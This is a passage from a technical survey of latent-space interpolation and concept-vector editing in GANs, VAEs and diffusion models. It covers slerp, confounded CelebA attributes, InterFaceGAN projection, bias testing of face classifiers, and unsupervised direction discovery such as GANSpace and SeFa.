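However, Kilcher's group tested vectors on opposite sides of the origin, where the straight line passes through the origin and the arc goes halfway around the sphere. This is an extreme case for both methods, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. The complaint about long, wandering arcs is therefore much weaker for ordinary pairs. The complaint about arithmetic still holds, although one can use straight sums for edits and slerp for transitions.

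Kilcher's group also measured how closely average vectors for CelebA labels satisfied an analogy. The error, relative to the average squared length, was 0.0056 with the new prior and 0.0075 with the normal prior. This is weak evidence for better arithmetic, because averages of large groups all lie near the origin, so even random groups would get a small error.

Leśniak and colleagues tried to reproduce the bad pictures near the origin and mostly couldn't. A DCGAN trained on CelebA produced noisy but face-like pictures there, even with 200 latent dimensions. These faces appeared only late in training, so the group suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon or used weak models. In another test, they trained a generator on vectors whose last 50 coordinates were always zero, then gave it vectors in which only those 50 were nonzero, and it still produced sensible faces. An off-distribution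 vector can therefore make the pictures worse, but how much worse depends on the model.

Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2019) proved in the later version of their work, *Distribution-Interpolation Trade off in Generative Models*, that with any ordinary prior, points on the straight line between two draws cannot all have the same distribution as the draws themselves. Suppose the midpoint of two independent draws always has the same distribution as a single draw. Then the average of four draws, which is the midpoint of two midpoints, must also have that distribution, and so must the average of eight, sixteen and so on. But if the prior has a finite mean, these averages get closer and closer to that mean. The distribution can only stay the same if every draw equals the mean, in which case the generator always produces the same picture.

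Kilcher's prior has a finite mean, so it can reduce the mismatch but not remove it. The proof does not apply to the Cauchy distribution, because its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The average of several Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw. However, some vectors drawn from it are enormous, and Leśniak and colleagues found that the generator produced faulty images from them.

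They suggested keeping the usual prior and using the Cauchy distribution only to plan the path. One converts both vectors so that their coordinates follow a Cauchy distribution, draws a straight line between them, and converts the points on the line back. The path is curved in the original space, but every point on it follows the usual prior.

They also found a flaw in Agustsson's correction, which assumes that the two vectors are unrelated. If the vectors are identical, the midpoint should be the same vector, but the correction divides it by 0.707 and makes it 41% too long. For two vectors of length 10 that are 60° apart, the corrected midpoint has a length of 12.2, while slerp gives 10. Slerp is therefore the safer choice for similar faces.

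### Measuring distance by the picture

None of these methods takes into account the images generated along the path. Two steps of equal size in the latent space can change the image by very different amounts. One may barely change a face, while another may turn it into a different person. *Latent Space Oddity* (Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg, 2017) proposed a measure of distance that depends on the generator, using Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of distances on curved surfaces.

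In the basic form of this idea, J is a table of how fast each pixel changes with each latent number. A small latent step dz changes the picture by about J dz, and the size of that change counts as the length of the step. The shortest path under this measure, called a geodesic, may curve through the latent space if that changes the picture less overall. Finding a geodesic requires a search, unlike slerp, which is a single formula.

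Leśniak and colleagues considered this the better approach for anyone who only wants good intermediate pictures. To check whether the generator works on the vectors it trained on, they recommended a path that preserves the prior. A path designed to avoid bad pictures could hide the generator's failures on those vectors.

The curvature may often be too small to matter. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reported that VAEs trained on CelebA faces and on photographs of house numbers had "surprisingly little curvature", so straight lines in latent space were close to geodesics. This could help explain why simple latent edits look plausible, but the experiments didn't include GANs.

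*LaDDer* (2020) addresses White's second principle more directly. It learns where the encodings of a VAE's training data lie, then looks for a "shortest likely path", which may be longer than a straight line so that it passes through dense regions. A MINE grid does something similar with stored photographs. *LaDDer* showed that its paths produced better transitions than straight lines for a few pairs of handwritten digits and faces.

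### When the right length isn't enough

A vector of 100 ones has a length of 10, which is typical of a sample from a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, but such a sample would almost never have equal coordinates. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, tried vectors of this kind in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, which turn a latent vector of random noise into a picture over many steps. Vectors with equal coordinates failed to produce a proper picture even at the most likely length, while random vectors rescaled to that length worked. The all-zero vector also failed, although the Gaussian is densest there.

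This matters for editing photographs, because running such a generator backwards to get a photograph's latent vector may produce one that doesn't look like Gaussian noise. Bodin's group did this for 200 photographs and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the spread of a vector's coordinates with the expected bell curve. Some vectors reproduced their photograph well but failed the test badly, and leaving those out removed many of the poor blends. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent vector is safe to edit.

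For combining vectors, the group gave a rule that covers any set of weights. Let α be the sum of the weights, β the sum of their squares and μ the mean of the prior. The weighted sum y then becomes

z = (1 − α/√β) μ + y/√β

For a standard Gaussian, μ is zero and the rule divides by √β, as Agustsson's correction does. For A − B + C, β is 3, so the rule divides by √3. Bodin's group extended the idea to averages of many pictures and to slices of the latent space, such as a five-dimensional one built from five pictures of sports cars. Slerp has no obvious counterpart for either. The rule still assumes independent starting vectors, so it has the same problem when they are similar.

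The group used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to compare the methods on 1,250 pairs of photographs. Both photographs in a pair showed the same kind of object, and the first measure was whether a classifier still classified the pictures in between as that kind of object. The second, Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the features of a set of generated pictures with those of real ones.

| Method | Classifier accuracy | FID (lower is better) |
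|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.92% | 199 |
| Slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 |
| Search for a path with likely lengths | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| Bodin's rule | 67.4% | 38.9 |

Straight-line interpolation failed almost completely here, whereas with DCGAN it had lowered the Inception score by 4% to 17%. The likely reason is the number of dimensions, since the midpoint vector is about 80 standard deviations too short here, compared with four to six for DCGAN. Bodin's rule beat slerp by less than three percentage points. The search took 30 seconds per path and did slightly worse than slerp, which took a hundredth of a second. Slerp was still a good method for a transition between two pictures eight years after White proposed it.

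### Latent spaces made of spheres

Another solution is to put the latent vectors on a sphere from the start. Leśniak and colleagues proved that slerp exactly preserves a uniform prior on a sphere. Earlier researchers had trained VAEs with spherical priors, but this approach is impractical for someone who wants to edit pictures with an existing model, because it requires training a new one.

A recent example is S²VAE, which Bond, Melanlioglu and colleagues (2026) designed in *Beyond Gaussian Bottlenecks* to compress information about three-dimensional scenes. It encodes the internal features of a vision network, such as those that represent depth and camera position, instead of pixels. The group argued that the direction of these features matters much more than their length, so a Gaussian latent space wastes capacity on length. At high compression, the spherical S²VAE recovered depth, camera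 position and the shape of the scene better than a Gaussian VAE did.

S²VAE divides the latent vector into groups of four or eight numbers and puts each group on its own small sphere, because training with one large sphere becomes unstable beyond about 20 dimensions. Bond's group chose this design for compression, but it would also affect interpolation. One would have to apply slerp to each sphere separately, and two random points on a small sphere are often far from 90° apart. With four numbers per group, about one pair in five is more than 120° apart, so the long arcs that Kilcher's group complained about would be fairly common.

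## How is a concept vector computed from labelled pictures, and what spoils it?

An edit that stays within the region the generator was trained on will probably give a plausible face, but it may still change features it shouldn't. Whether it does depends on the concept vector, and therefore on the labelled pictures used to compute it.

### The recipe

Hou, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training*, computed a smile vector as a difference of means. Their model has an encoder and a latent space of 100 numbers, and the procedure has four steps:

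1. Encode 2,000 photographs of smiling faces and average their latent vectors.
2. Do the same for 2,000 photographs of unsmiling faces.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Encode the face to be edited, add the difference multiplied by a coefficient, and decode the sum.

When the coefficient was raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the smile gradually widened. A coefficient of 1 is a natural choice because it moves a face as far as the average unsmiling face is from the average smiling one. Larger values exaggerate the smile and eventually push the face's latent vector outside the distribution the generator was trained on.

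Two thousand faces per group is plenty. If each of the 100 latent numbers has a variance of about 1, the random error in the difference between the two averages has a typical length of √(100 × 2/2000), or 0.32. With three faces per group it would be 8.2, nearly the length of a whole latent vector. But more photographs don't help if the smiling and unsmiling groups also differ in some other way, the problem Larsen and colleagues had warned about.

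### Why removing a smile made people look male

White ran an online service that automatically added smiles to pictures of faces or removed them. Faces that lost their smile also became more masculine. The reason was that women in CelebA smile more often than men:

| Share of all photographs | Smiling | Not smiling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Women | 31% | 27% | 58% |
| Everyone | 48% | 52% | 100% |

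According to this table, 40% of the men smile and 53% of the women. (White's caption gives 42% and 58%, but those are the shares of men and women in the dataset.)

A simple additive model shows what this does to the smile vector. Suppose every face's latent vector is a common starting point b, plus a vector S if the person smiles, plus a vector M if the person is male, plus individual variation that averages out. Men make up 17/48 of the smiling faces and 25/52 of the unsmiling ones, so the two averages are

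smiling: b + S + 0.35 M

not smiling: b + 0.48 M

and their difference is S − 0.13 M. Adding this vector makes a face slightly less male, and subtracting it makes the face slightly more male, which is the error that White saw. With a coefficient of −2, the edit would add about a quarter of the full step from female to male.

Every other property that is more common in one group contributes in the same way. Its share is its frequency among smiling faces minus its frequency among unsmiling ones. An open mouth is a much bigger problem than sex:

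| Share of all photographs | Smiling | Not smiling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | 36% | 12% | 48% |
| Mouth closed | 12% | 40% | 52% |

Here the share is 36/48 − 12/52, or +0.52, so the smile vector also contains about half of an "open mouth" vector. The real latent space may not be this additive, but the model uses only a table of labels to predict which way an edit will go wrong and roughly how badly.

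### Balancing the groups

White solved this by repeating some photographs until the groups matched. In the first table, one can count each smiling man 31/17 times, or about 1.8, and each unsmiling man 27/25 times. Men then make up half of each group, so M cancels in the difference between the two averages. Equivalently, one can compute one smile vector from the men and another from the women, then average the two. In White's example picture, the balanced vector removed a smile without making the face more male.

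Smiling correlates with being female in CelebA because of the photographs the dataset happens to contain. Its correlation with an open mouth is mostly physical, but balancing works for that pair too. White used balancing to compute separate vectors for the smile and the open mouth, and showed a grid of faces in which the smile changes along one axis and the mouth along the other.

Balancing only works for properties that somebody has labelled, and it gets harder with each added property. Balancing ten yes-or-no properties requires 1,024 groups, and some of these, such as women with mustaches, will be nearly empty. Filling those groups by repeating the same few photographs would bring back the random error that large groups are supposed to remove.

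Under the additive model, one can also separate two vectors with algebra. If S stands for smiling and O for an open mouth, the uncorrected vectors are S + 0.52 O for smiling and O + 0.52 S for an open mouth. Subtracting 0.52 times the second from the first removes O and leaves 0.73 S.

### Making the labels with a program

Balancing only works for traits that the dataset labels. VAEs tend to produce blurry pictures, so White tried to sharpen them by computing a vector from CelebA's "blurry" label and subtracting it. The pictures became sharper, but also brighter. White concluded that CelebA's labellers were more likely to call a dark picture blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so balancing couldn't fix this.

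He therefore made the blurry pictures himself by running a large set of training photographs through a blur filter. He encoded both versions and subtracted the average encoding of the originals from that of the blurred copies. Each photograph appears in both groups, so everything except the blur cancels, including properties that nobody has thought of. In the examples, subtracting this synthetic vector sharpened the pictures without the other changes. The method needs a program that can add the property to a photograph, which is hard for a property like old age.

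### A concept vector as a classifier

White wanted a number that would show how good a concept vector was. He took the dot product of a face's latent vector with the concept vector, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results. A high score suggests that the face has the property, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or no. He called this AtDot and compared it with systems trained specifically to recognise CelebA's 40 properties. The last column gives the supervised system with the best average:

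| Property | AtDot, VAE | AtDot, GAN | Supervised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 87% | 68% | 92% |
| Mouth open | 78% | 67% | 92% |
| Male | 81% | 80% | 98% |
| Bald | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Blurry | 95% | 95% | 84% |
| Average of all 40 | 86% | 84% | 87% |

Rare properties such as baldness inflate the high average scores of models trained without labels. Hou and colleagues list a weak baseline, built on the features of an object-recognition network, that scored 51% on big lips and 64% on high cheekbones but 97% on baldness. It also scored 94% on blurriness, ten points above the supervised system in the table.

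Smiling is more informative because the dataset is split almost evenly between smiling and non-smiling faces. Always answering "not smiling" would be right 52% of the time. The VAE's vector improves on that by 35 percentage points and the GAN's by only 16, although the two averages differ by only two points. White also plotted an ROC curve for the smile vector, which compares correct and false detections at every cut-off and is a better measure than accuracy for rare properties.

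High accuracy doesn't show that a vector is clean, either. Labelling every open mouth a smile and every closed mouth a non-smile would be right for 36% + 40% = 76% of the faces, a higher accuracy than the GAN's smile vector achieves. Mixing some "open mouth" into a smile vector can therefore raise its accuracy as a classifier while making it worse for editing.

### InterFaceGAN

A plain GAN has no encoder, so one can't use a labelled set of photographs directly. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced InterFaceGAN, which uses labelled pictures made by the generator instead. They drew 500,000 random latent vectors of 512 numbers each and passed them through PGGAN, which generates faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels. A classifier trained on CelebA's labels then scored every face for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, and they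 calculated pose from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth.

For each property, the group kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, since the classifier was less reliable in between. They used 70% of these to train a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary that best separates two sets of points. The concept vector is the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it, scaled to length 1.

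| Accuracy of the boundary | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining high and low scorers | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| The other 480,000 faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

The first row leaves out the difficult cases, so the second row is a better guide to how the latent space is arranged. Some of the errors in the second row may come from the classifier rather than the boundary.

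Because the vector has length 1 and the prior is a standard Gaussian, the coefficient is measured in standard deviations. According to Shen and colleagues, fewer than one random draw in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary. Edits beyond this distance produced faces that no longer looked like the same person. The group also labelled 4,000 defective pictures by hand, computed a "quality" vector, and used it to repair some of the generator's mistakes.

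### When a classifier gives the same vector as a difference of means

InterFaceGAN looks like a different method from subtracting averages, but in this latent space the two should give nearly the same direction. This is easiest to show for the linear discriminant, a standard classifier with an exact formula. Let d be the difference of means, p the share of faces with the property, and W the covariance within the groups, a table of how the latent numbers vary together among faces with the same label. The linear discriminant is then

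w = W⁻¹ d

The covariance of all the faces together, T, also includes the gap between the two groups:

T = W + p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Multiplying T by w gives

T w = d + p(1 − p) d (dᵀ W⁻¹ d) = k d

where k is a positive number, because everything in the last bracket collapses into a single number. So w = k T⁻¹ d. If T is a multiple of the identity, meaning that all latent numbers have the same variance and none are correlated, T⁻¹ only changes the length of d. The discriminant and the difference of means then point the same way.

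Random draws from a standard Gaussian satisfy this condition by design. Keeping only the highest and lowest scorers stretches the distribution, but if the score depends on a single direction d, the stretch is along d and doesn't change the result. With this much data and symmetry, an SVM should find almost the same direction as a linear discriminant. The result also helps explain why AtDot worked reasonably well, since training pulls a VAE's encodings towards the same Gaussian.

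When T is not a multiple of the identity, the two vectors point in the same direction only if d lies along one of T's principal axes. Suppose there are two latent numbers, and smiling raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone, so d = (1, 0). If both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each group, the discriminant is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second number alone can't be used to detect a smile, but subtracting 0.8 times it from the first cancels some of the noise in the first. This helps in recognising a smile, but using the discriminant to edit a picture would also change the second number, which smiling doesn't affect.

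*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness of classifier weights and instead uses a pattern vector, which is fitted by predicting the activations from the label rather than the label from the activations. With labels of −1 and 1, the least-squares solution is exactly half the difference of means, so it has the same direction as the vector from the older method.

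None of these choices removes a correlation between labels. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) points out that if men and women smile at different rates in the training data, a classifier's boundary for smiling will be tilted, and moving along its normal will change gender as well.

### Removing a second concept by projection

Shen and colleagues measured entanglement in PGGAN in two ways. They calculated the cosine of the angle between each pair of concept vectors, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way. They also calculated how strongly the classifier's scores correlated across all 500,000 faces.

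| Pair | Cosine between vectors | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |

If the scores rose in exact proportion to distance along the vectors, the two columns would be identical, because independent Gaussian numbers produce correlated scores only if the two directions overlap. The small negative value for smile and gender has the same sign as the error in White's smile vector. Positive scores mean "male", "old" and "wearing glasses", so the table reflects a dataset of celebrities in which most people wearing glasses are older men.

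To change age without changing gender, the group subtracted the part of the age vector that lies along the gender vector:

new vector = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

If n₁ is the age vector, n₂ is the gender vector and their cosine is 0.49, the projected vector is n₁ − 0.49 n₂. Its dot product with n₂ is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, so the gender score should not change. The effect on age is weaker, because each unit of the projected vector, before rescaling, raises the age score by 0.76 instead of 1. In the example pictures, the original age vector turned a woman into an old man, while the projected one kept her gender. The group also added glasses while holding both age and gender fixed.

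Projection makes sense here because the latent numbers are independent random draws. With encoded photographs, a correlation may instead come from which people are in the dataset, and then projection can overshoot. For example, if S and O are equally long and at right angles, and the uncorrected vectors are S + 0.52 O for smiling and O + 0.52 S for an open mouth, then projecting the second vector out of the first leaves a multiple of S − 0.52 O. This would close the mouth while adding a smile, an error as large as the original but in the opposite direction.

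In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured side effects directly by editing 2,000 generated faces and scoring them again. Moving PGGAN's faces along the age vector raised the age score by 0.50, the "male" score by 0.35 and the glasses score by 0.08. Moving them along the glasses vector raised the glasses score by 0.24, the age score by 0.19 and the "male" score by 0.37, so it affected the "male" score more than the glasses score. The glasses vector also raised the age score more than the age vector raised the glasses score, a difference that the angle between the two vectors can't show. Both these scores and the ones used to compute the vectors came from a classifier trained on CelebA's labels, so the test could miss any error that the classifier shared with the vectors.

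StyleGAN, a later generator, shows a different limit of projection. It first converts the Gaussian latent vector into a second vector, w, which doesn't follow a fixed distribution. In the space of w, the concept vectors were almost at right angles and generally had smaller side effects, but making a person older still raised the glasses score by 0.20. Shen and colleagues suggested that StyleGAN had learned an age direction that included glasses but was at right angles to the glasses direction. Projection subtracts almost nothing in that case. Because the generator isn't linear, two vectors at right angles can still affect the same property.

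### Training the vectors to be perpendicular

Erogullari and colleagues found the old CelebA correlations in newer networks. In the activations of two image classifiers, the vectors for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" pointed in similar directions. In a diffusion autoencoder, a newer kind of image generator that includes an encoder, the "necktie" vector also added mustaches and eyeglasses.

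Their remedy is to adjust all the vectors together, with a penalty that grows as the angle between any two of them moves away from a right angle. If the penalty is weighted too heavily, the vectors end up perpendicular but meaningless. With moderate weights, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and, on average, still separated pictures with and without each property about as well as before. Separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young".

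In a few example faces, the adjusted vector adds a necktie with much less change to the rest of the picture. A second experiment provides stronger evidence, because the group created the correlation themselves. They stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier would learn to use the date as a shortcut. They also put a white box on half of the dated pictures and 10% of the undated ones. Under the additive model, an uncorrected "date" vector would contain 0.40 of a "box" vector.

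The group then subtracted the date from the classifier's activations. Subtracting the uncorrected vector improved accuracy slightly on pictures that all had a date, but sharply reduced it on clean pictures. With the corrected vector, the classifier did well on both. But perpendicular vectors aren't always the right goal. A real smile raises the cheeks, so a smile vector with no effect on the cheekbones may produce an unnatural face.

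### What this does to tests of face classifiers

One way to test a classifier for bias is to edit one property of a face, keep everything else the same, and see whether the classifier's answer changes. An entangled vector makes this test unreliable because it changes other properties too.

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, ran such a test on a classifier that detects smiles. They computed vectors for properties such as youth, heavy makeup and beards from 800 encoded faces with each property and 800 without, and balanced both groups for smiling and for sex. With f for the classifier, G for the generator and d for a concept vector, they measured the average of

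f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))

over many random faces. Adding makeup or changing a person's apparent age shifted the smile score, and sometimes flipped the classifier's answer, although the mouth looked the same to the researchers.

This could mean that the classifier treats makeup as evidence of a smile. But even after balancing, the makeup vector also changed hair length and added or removed beards, so the classifier may have reacted to one of those changes instead. Denton and colleagues pointed out both explanations. To tell them apart, they proposed asking people which other properties seemed to change, but left that for later work.

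For *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) had people label 5,000 StyleGAN2 faces, then computed concept vectors from the labels. They didn't use a classifier to label the faces because its biases would have leaked into the vectors. They wanted to vary skin colour and hair length separately, because the two were correlated in the photographs behind an earlier finding that gender classifiers made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on other groups.

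The group then made each vector perpendicular to all the others. Before this correction, shortening a person's hair also made the face more masculine. The group produced 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. People labelled these pictures too, and the analysis used their labels instead of the attributes the edits were meant to produce. The two rounds of labelling took about 520,000 judgments.

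In a regression on all the labelled properties, hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and gender affected the two classifiers' error rates, while skin colour had a negligible effect. Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the photographs had made a bias about hair length look like one about skin colour. This result may not hold for other tasks. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) tested an attractiveness classifier with generated faces and found a bias in favour of pale skin that simpler changes to the pictures had not revealed.

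The corrected vectors still had side effects. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which may be why long hair didn't make the classifiers worse at recognising men. The analysis could adjust for beards because people had labelled them. But turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman also tended to add earrings, and the group noticed this only after the labelling was finished. Earrings could have helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women in particular, which would have hidden some of the skin-colour effect the experiment was designed to detect.

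## Can concept vectors be found without labels, and in which layer should one look?

With labelled pictures, one can only find vectors for properties that someone thought to label. CelebA's 40 labels describe faces, for example, so they are no use for a generator that draws churches. From 2019, several groups looked for concept vectors without labelled pictures, and needed another way to choose among directions in the latent space.

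### Directions of largest change

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. It then looks at right angles to that direction for the largest remaining variation, and so on. PCA finds nothing in raw latent vectors, because draws from a standard Gaussian vary equally in every direction. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, therefore applied it further inside the generator, where the network has already stretched some directions more than others. For StyleGAN, which converts the latent vector z into a second vector w, the method has four steps:

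1. Draw a million random vectors z.
2. Convert each one to w with StyleGAN's own network.
3. Run PCA on the million vectors w.
4. Add a multiple of one component to the w of a picture, and look at what changes.

This took about two minutes on a desktop computer. BigGAN, which generates images of 1,000 kinds of object, has no w, so the group ran PCA on the activations of its first layer, then used linear regression to find the change in z that corresponds to each component.

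In a StyleGAN2 model of faces, the first 100 of 512 components captured 85% of the variance. In all the models the group tried, only the first 20 or so components made large changes to viewpoint and shape. The group also compared the components with random directions, a control that the first face arithmetic lacked. When they fixed the first eight coordinates and randomised the other 504, the generator drew different cats in roughly the same pose, but when they fixed eight random directions instead, almost everything changed. The evidence for this comparison is again a set of example pictures.

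Many components were entangled. One turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. Adding it only at the first three of StyleGAN's 18 layers turned the head with fewer side effects. Restricting edits to certain layers did not remove every side effect. Making a car sportier still added an open road, and turning a dog often opened its mouth. The "wrinkles" edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child's face. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, retested GANSpace and also found that its edits can be highly entangled. They got cleaner edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for coordinates that are statistically independent, not just uncorrelated as in PCA.

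Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, did without the sampling. Their method, SeFa, uses the fact that the first step of most generators is linear:

y = Az + b

Here A is a matrix of weights. Moving z by α along a direction n changes y by αAn, whatever z was. SeFa looks for the directions of length 1 that make An longest, which are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.)

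Suppose A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then AᵀA has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 9, and (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue 1. A step of length 1 along the first eigenvector changes y by √9 = 3, and an equal step along the second changes it by 1, so SeFa ranks the first direction higher. With a real generator, the calculation takes less than a second.

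Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, which uses labels. They moved 2,000 of PGGAN's faces along each direction and scored the results with a classifier. Each side effect below is the largest change among the other three properties in the table.

| Property | Intended change, InterFaceGAN | Intended change, SeFa | Side effect, InterFaceGAN | Side effect, SeFa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | 0.51 | −0.09 (age) | −0.11 (gender) |
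| Gender | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.20 (age) | 0.46 (age) |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.35 (gender) | −0.25 (gender) |
| Eyeglasses | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.37 (gender) | 0.55 (gender) |

SeFa did well on pose but had no direction for eyeglasses. Its eyeglasses and gender rows contain the same scores, and the direction used for both raised the "male" score six times as much as the glasses score. Shen and Zhou explained that SeFa looks for large variations and glasses are too small a one. Labels gave better results where they existed, but SeFa also found directions for hairstyles and brightness, for which there was no ready classifier.

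*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as roughly PCA on the weights and GANSpace as PCA on the latent vectors. For BigGAN, the two methods should find the same directions if both use only the first layer, which computes y = Az + b. When z is a standard Gaussian, the covariance of y is AAᵀ, and regressing the principal components of y back onto z gives the eigenvectors of AᵀA. GANSpace would then be a slow way to estimate the eigenvectors that SeFa calculates directly from the weights.

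Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, independently found the same calculation and timed it on BigGAN. It took 327 milliseconds, compared with 14 hours for GANSpace, though Härkönen's group had reported 1.5 hours for GANSpace. Contrary to the theory, GANSpace's directions weren't at right angles, and several of them had the same effect. The sampling and regression seem to have introduced errors.

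### Directions that a second network can tell apart

A large change isn't necessarily a simple one. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, preferred directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. They started with a set of K candidate directions and a second network, the reconstructor. Each training step draws a random z, picks direction number k, and moves z along it by a random amount ε between −6 and 6. The reconstructor sees the pictures from before and after the move and has to guess both k and ε. Training adjusts the reconstructor and the directions together to reduce

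error in guessing k + 0.25 × error in guessing ε

and leaves the generator alone. If two directions both zoom and brighten, the reconstructor will confuse them, so training pushes them towards different effects. Guessing ε matters too. Without that term, some directions turned every picture into the same one, which is easy to recognise and useless for editing.

Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision then judged every direction on ten random pictures. A direction counted as interpretable if it had the same effect on all ten pictures and changed a single, easily understood factor.

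| | Digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's accuracy, random directions | 46% | 85% | 60% | 76% |
| Reconstructor's accuracy, coordinate axes | 48% | 89% | 82% | 66% |
| Reconstructor's accuracy, learned directions | 88% | 99% | 90% | 85% |
| Interpretable, random directions | 6% | 0% | 29% | 19% |
| Interpretable, coordinate axes | 0% | 0% | 22% | 66% |
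| Interpretable, learned directions | 47% | 26% | 30% | 69% |

For anime faces, the reconstructor was almost always right, but people could interpret only a quarter of the directions. A network can evidently detect a change that has no simple description. For celebrity faces, the learned directions were hardly more interpretable than random ones.

In BigGAN, changing one latent number at a time did almost as well as using the learned directions, probably because of the model's design. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues note that BigGAN splits its latent vector into six pieces and feeds each to a different level of the generator. Changing one number therefore affects only one level, while a random direction affects all six.

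The share of directions that are interpretable also depends on how many there are. In BigGAN, people found 30% interpretable with 15 directions and 69% with 120. With only a few directions, the reconstructor can tell them apart even if each changes several things. One of the 120 turned the background white and left the object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used it to generate pictures with the object's outline marked, then trained another network on them to find the main object in real photographs. That network did about as well as others trained with the same amount of supervision.

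These directions don't have to be at right angles to each other, unlike SeFa's. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) uses the method for this reason.

### Imitating a camera

White had made a blur vector by running photographs through a blur filter. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, extended this idea to any edit that a program can carry out, such as zooming, shifting or changing the colour. They searched for the vector w that minimises the average of

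‖G(z + αw) − edit(G(z), α)‖²

where G is the generator and edit(G(z), α) is the picture after the program has, say, enlarged it by an amount that depends on α. (This w is a direction in the latent space and has nothing to do with StyleGAN's w.) When a shift leaves part of the picture empty, the error ignores that part, and the generator fills it in. Moving a daisy down produced sky above it, and moving it up produced more grass.

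The vectors worked only over a limited range. A Persian cat stopped getting larger in the image after some point, and Jahanian's group couldn't rotate a pizza at all. The same colour vector that turned red sports cars blue didn't recolour fire engines. The group suspected that the training photographs were the cause, since nearly all the fire engines in them are red. To test this, they measured how much each property varied in the photographs of 100 kinds of object, and how far the vector could change it. The correlation between the two was 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical shift, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal shift. None of these is likely to be due to chance, but the correlation for horizontal shift accounts for only 8% of the differences between kinds of object.

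A second experiment is better evidence because it changed the training data. The group added edited copies of the pictures to the training data for a generator of handwritten digits, and the generator's vectors then worked over a wider range. Training the generator and the vector together extended the range further. The same approach failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found similar zoom and shift vectors without any training. The first layer of BigGAN turns z into a grid of four by four cells, and shifting this grid by one cell should shift the finished picture by a quarter of its width. Let P be the matrix that shifts the grid. Leaving out a correction for the cells that the shift empties, the best direction is

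q = (AᵀA)⁻¹ Aᵀ (P − I) b

Here b is the layer's output for z = 0, the average latent vector, and (P − I)b is the change that would shift this output by one cell. The rest of the formula finds the step in z that comes closest to producing that change. The effects were similar to those of Jahanian's vectors, and the calculation was about 10,000 times faster.

Moving far in any straight line makes the latent vector z too long, so Spingarn Eliezer's group also moved z along an arc towards the chosen direction, without changing its length. This kept the pictures natural but changed z's other coordinates. When they zoomed in on a dog, it also moved to the middle, because BigGAN draws small dogs anywhere and large ones mostly in the centre. The group then moved z along a smaller circle, which changes only its components along the zoom direction and the direction with the weakest effect. The average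 sideways shift fell to 0.01 of the picture's width, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the other paths, though the dogs ended up slightly smaller.

### Someone still has to name the directions

Jahanian's vectors are named from the start because someone chose the edit each one makes. PCA, SeFa and the reconstructor produce numbered directions, and a person has to find out what each one does. GANSpace includes sliders for this. An 18-layer StyleGAN has 171 ranges of consecutive layers, so the first 20 components alone allow 3,420 different edits, and a person has to try each one on several pictures.

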